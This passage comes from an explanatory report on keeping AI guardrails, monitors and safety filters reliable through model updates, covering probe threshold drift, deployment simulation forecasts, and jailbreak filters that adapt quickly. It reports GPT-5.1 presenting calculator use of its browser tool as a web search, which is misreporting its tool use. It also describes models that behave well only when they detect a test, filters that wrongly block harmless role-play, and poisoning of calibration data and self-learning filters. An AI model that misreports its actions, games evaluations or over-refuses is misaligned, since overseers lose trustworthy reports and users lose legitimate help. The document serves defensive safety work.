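Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured what can happen without them. They set each activation probe, which reads a language model's internal activity, to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then updated the language model without changing the probe or its threshold. The share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. At a million prompts a day, that would raise false alarms from about 10,000 to 150,000.

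The probes still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost as well as before, with AUROC changing by no more than 0.0058. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the order stays the same but more harmless prompts cross the threshold. A company that rechecked only the ranking would have missed the problem. Updates affect a judge that reads text less than a probe, because they don't change how the judge scores a given sentence, but the assistant may start writing different sentences.

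Shire and Kim found that the filter could be repaired with little effort by scoring a stored set of harmless prompts with the new model and resetting the threshold so that 1% were flagged again. The stored set then needs protection from tampering. With 1,000 prompts, the threshold sits near the tenth-highest score, so adding ten very high-scoring harmful prompts to the set can push the threshold above almost every other prompt's score. When the researchers planted prompts in this way, the filter flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. A check of the filter should therefore also test it on known harmful prompts from every category that matters.

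### Comparing, limiting and undoing updates

A company can keep a share of its traffic on an old checkpoint to separate the effects of an update from changes in the outside world. Suppose the judge flags 1% of conversations in September and 1.2% in October, and 5% of users are still on September's version. If their rate stayed at 1%, the update is the likely cause. If it also rose to 1.2%, the cause is probably something other than the update, such as a news story that led more people to ask about medicines. With 50,000 conversations a day on the old version, chance would typically move its rate by less than 0.1 percentage points, so a difference of 0.2 would stand out.

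The company should assign users to the old version at random and keep them there for weeks, so that slow harms have time to appear. It still has to give them urgent safety fixes. For the rarest harms, the comparison is too small to help, because 50,000 conversations a day would contain only about five harmful ones.

Limits on how far one update can move the model are meant to stop a single bad batch of data from doing much damage. The usual limit, on the KL divergence, restricts the average change but not which behaviours change. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) trained a Llama 3.1 model on a series of tasks. On average, attacks on the model succeeded 44.2% of the time without protection, 43.6% with a KL limit, and 18.3% when training examples were chosen by how strongly each would change the model.

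*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) instead presents a method meant to make the original safety training more durable. At the method's best setting, two models kept more of their safety score as later training on ordinary instructions moved them away from their starting points.

Small changes can also compound. If a gate lets each nightly version be 1% more harmful than the last, the rate of harm could rise by 35% in a month and reach 38 times its original level in a year. The gate should compare each candidate with a fixed older version as well as with the previous night's version.

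Rollback limits how long a mistake lasts once someone finds it, but it doesn't undo harm the bad version has already done to people. The company has to restore the old checkpoint's weights and the filters, thresholds, standing instructions and stored notes that ran with it. It also has to keep the withdrawn version's conversations out of training, or the next version may learn the same fault from them.

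### Rehearsing a release on old conversations

A release gate assesses a version that nobody has used yet. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method for this called Deployment Simulation. OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last answer and has the new model write a replacement. A grader counts how many replacements contain each kind of bad behaviour, which gives a forecast for the new model. After release, OpenAI tests the forecast by running the same grader, with the same instructions, on real traffic.

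The study covered about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. For GPT-5.4, the team forecast the rates of 20 behaviours, including sexual content and lying about tool use. Across the models studied, the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If a behaviour occurred in 10 of every 100,000 messages, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7.

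The forecasts weren't made entirely before release. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues registered a set on 6 March 2026, then improved the simulation and registered a new set on 20 April. GPT-5.4 was already in use by then, but nobody on the team had looked at the results. The published figures come from the April forecasts, so they test the method fairly but don't show how accurate OpenAI's forecasts were on the day of release.

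The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. Across three releases, it was right in 12 of the 13 cases in which a kind of disallowed content became at least 1.5 times as common or as rare. OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts were right in 7. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that every behaviour would stay as common as in GPT-5.2, although it had the smaller error for 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed substantially. That is useful in a gate, which is meant to catch changes, but a company can't know in advance which behaviours will change.

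Simulated conversations can reveal a new problem before release but badly underestimate how common it will be. GPT-5.1 had begun using its browser tool to do arithmetic while presenting this as a web search, a behaviour called "calculator hacking". Williams and colleagues found that an automated audit of the simulated conversations would have revealed this before release, even though nobody had written a test for it. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 messages and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Anyone relying on that forecast to approve the release would have expected a large drop from GPT-5.2's rate of 11, when in fact the rate roughly tripled.

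The team traces most of its largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live product. It suspects the main cause was generating the answers with different software from the system that serves users, which it has since addressed. Tools are also hard to simulate realistically because the web pages and files they read keep changing. For coding agents, the team had another language model imitate the tools, with access to the original session and a copy of the code. A judge asked to pick the real session out of a pair then chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

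Old conversations also have the advantage of not looking like tests. When researchers asked GPT-5.2 to identify evaluations, it flagged 5.1% of simulated conversations, 5.4% of real ones and at least 98.9% of standard tests. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would therefore have little evidence that it was being tested.

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. In a product with a million messages a day, a harm just below that limit could still occur in nearly five messages a day. The company needs deliberate attacks and targeted tests to look for such cases.

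The forecasts also predict what the grader will flag, which may differ from the true rate of harm. If the grader accepted the advice about ibuprofen both before and after release, the forecast would look perfect. The simulation produces only one answer per conversation, so it can't show what happens when the man looking for his former partner rewords his request after a refusal.

### What outsiders can test

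Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) repeated the simulation with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Its forecasts for the three newest models were off by a factor of about three on average. That is accurate enough to distinguish common faults from rare ones, but not to detect a doubling in a fault's rate.

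GPT-5.1 also used its browser as a calculator about as often on WildChat conversations as in live use. But for the six behaviours most closely tied to agents' work, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. Most of these public conversations are short chats that involve no such work. An outside auditor could use them to check a chat assistant but would learn much less about a coding agent.

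### Learning through notes

A company can avoid some of the risks of retraining by changing something smaller than the model, such as the notes it can consult. In *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026), agents learned only through written notes while their weights stayed fixed. The agents attempted 97 simulated customer-service tasks at a bank, four times each, and after each attempt wrote a note they could look up later.

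In one condition, the agent received only a verdict on whether it had succeeded. After a failure, it could note what to avoid but not guess at the right answer. In another, it also received a correction after a failure, which gave the right sequence of actions. Mistral Large succeeded 6.4% of the time without notes, 10.3% with notes based on verdicts and 17.0% with notes based on corrections. Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 24.8% to 39.7% with corrections. Each model also did better when it read the other's notes.

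These results all measure success at the task, with feedback that was always correct. Each condition ran only once, and the authors work for the company that makes the memory system. Real feedback would include the thumbs-up for the ibuprofen answer, which could become a note to repeat it. If good notes help other models, bad ones can probably mislead them too. Still, staff can read and delete a note, while a single lesson is hard to find and remove from a model's weights.

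### Filters that learn from a few attacks

Safety filters are another small part that a company can update quickly. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed watching for new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, and adapting to them from a handful of examples. The researchers had a language model write many variants of each example, then retrained a filter on them. With one example of each of six kinds of attack, the filter cut the success rate of similar attacks by a factor of more than 240, and the success rate of modified versions by a factor of more than 15. Refusals of harmless requests rose slightly.

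*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) later looked more closely at what a filter loses when it learns a new attack. It updated a small filter on ten kinds of attack, and the filter needed a median of two update steps to reach its best result on each. It also compared retraining the whole filter with adjusting a small set of added weights. Both methods typically caught every held-out attack, but F1 on ordinary prompts was 80% after full retraining and 85% after the smaller update.

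The 80% may be worse than it sounds. The ordinary test set had 640 harmful prompts and 314 harmless ones. If the F1 score counts harmful prompts as the positive class, a filter that blocked everything would score

2 × 640 / (2 × 640 + 314) = 80.3%.

It would also catch every attack. The F1 score alone can't show whether full retraining produced such a filter, so a company should measure false refusals separately.

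Ming and colleagues studied six threats at Sangfor, and for two of them the updated filter wrongly blocked fewer harmless requests. The original filter caught 43% of requests for help with gambling and wrongly blocked 18% of harmless requests on the subject. After the update, it caught 99% and wrongly blocked 1.5%. For attacks disguised as role-play, the original filter caught 97% but blocked 67% of harmless role-play. The update reduced these wrongful blocks to 1.7%. Each batch of training data contained about as many harmless examples as harmful ones, including some that differed from attacks only in the user's intent.

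To prevent forgetting, Sangfor retrains the filter each time from its original base, on all the data it has kept. It deploys a new version only if that version scores at least 95 F1 on the new threat and loses no more than five points on any earlier one. After six rounds, no score on six general safety tests was more than 0.3 points below its starting level, although one had dropped by more than three points in an earlier round.

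*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) avoids retraining old filters. Developers train a separate filter for each new threat and update only the component that chooses which filter sees a request. This keeps the old filters from forgetting anything, but the right filter can't catch a threat if that component sends the request to another one. For cases with few failures, Kim and colleagues argue against retraining and store written rules instead.

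### How fast should a system adapt?

A frozen system gets worse as people find new ways to attack it. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a jailbreak detector on one month of data from 2023 and left it unchanged. The share of attacks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. Delaying updates also harms honest users when a filter is overcautious. Sangfor's filter, for example, blocked two thirds of harmless role-play.

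Fast updates can also require little human work. When the team retrained its detector every week on the detector's own verdicts, the detector caught 99.7% of attacks and wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts. Retraining on human labels did no better. At Sangfor, closing a new threat takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand, and the system closed 14 of 15 threats in about two months.

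The argument for updating slowly is that a system can otherwise change faster than anyone can check whether the changes are safe. Suppose one update in 100 makes the assistant more harmful and the gate catches 90% of those. About one harmful version would get through every three years with nightly updates, and nearly two a year with an update every five hours. Far fewer would get through with monthly updates if each carried the same risk, although an update containing a month of changes could be more dangerous.

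Automatic learning is also weakest against the attacks that most need a quick response. The self-trained detector from Piet and colleagues caught only 10% and 14% of the successful attacks from two automated methods it had never seen. It learned well because the attacks in its data changed slowly, and the researchers assumed that attackers weren't trying to evade it. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a detector that started with one week of labelled data instead of a month did slightly worse with self-training than without it. An attacker who knows that a system learns from its traffic can also try to mislead it by sending traffic for it to learn from.

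Many dangers don't change from day to day. The interaction between warfarin and ibuprofen will be the same tomorrow, so the company gains little by letting each night's ratings change the answer. Quick updates matter more for new jailbreaks, because waiting a month gives attackers a month to use them.

At Sangfor, keeping people involved takes little time. Staff spend about two hours confirming each threat and preparing evidence, out of at least 16 hours in total. The company keeps this step to make the system harder to poison. Similarly, *Persona Guardrail* lets live signals start an investigation but never change the active policy automatically.
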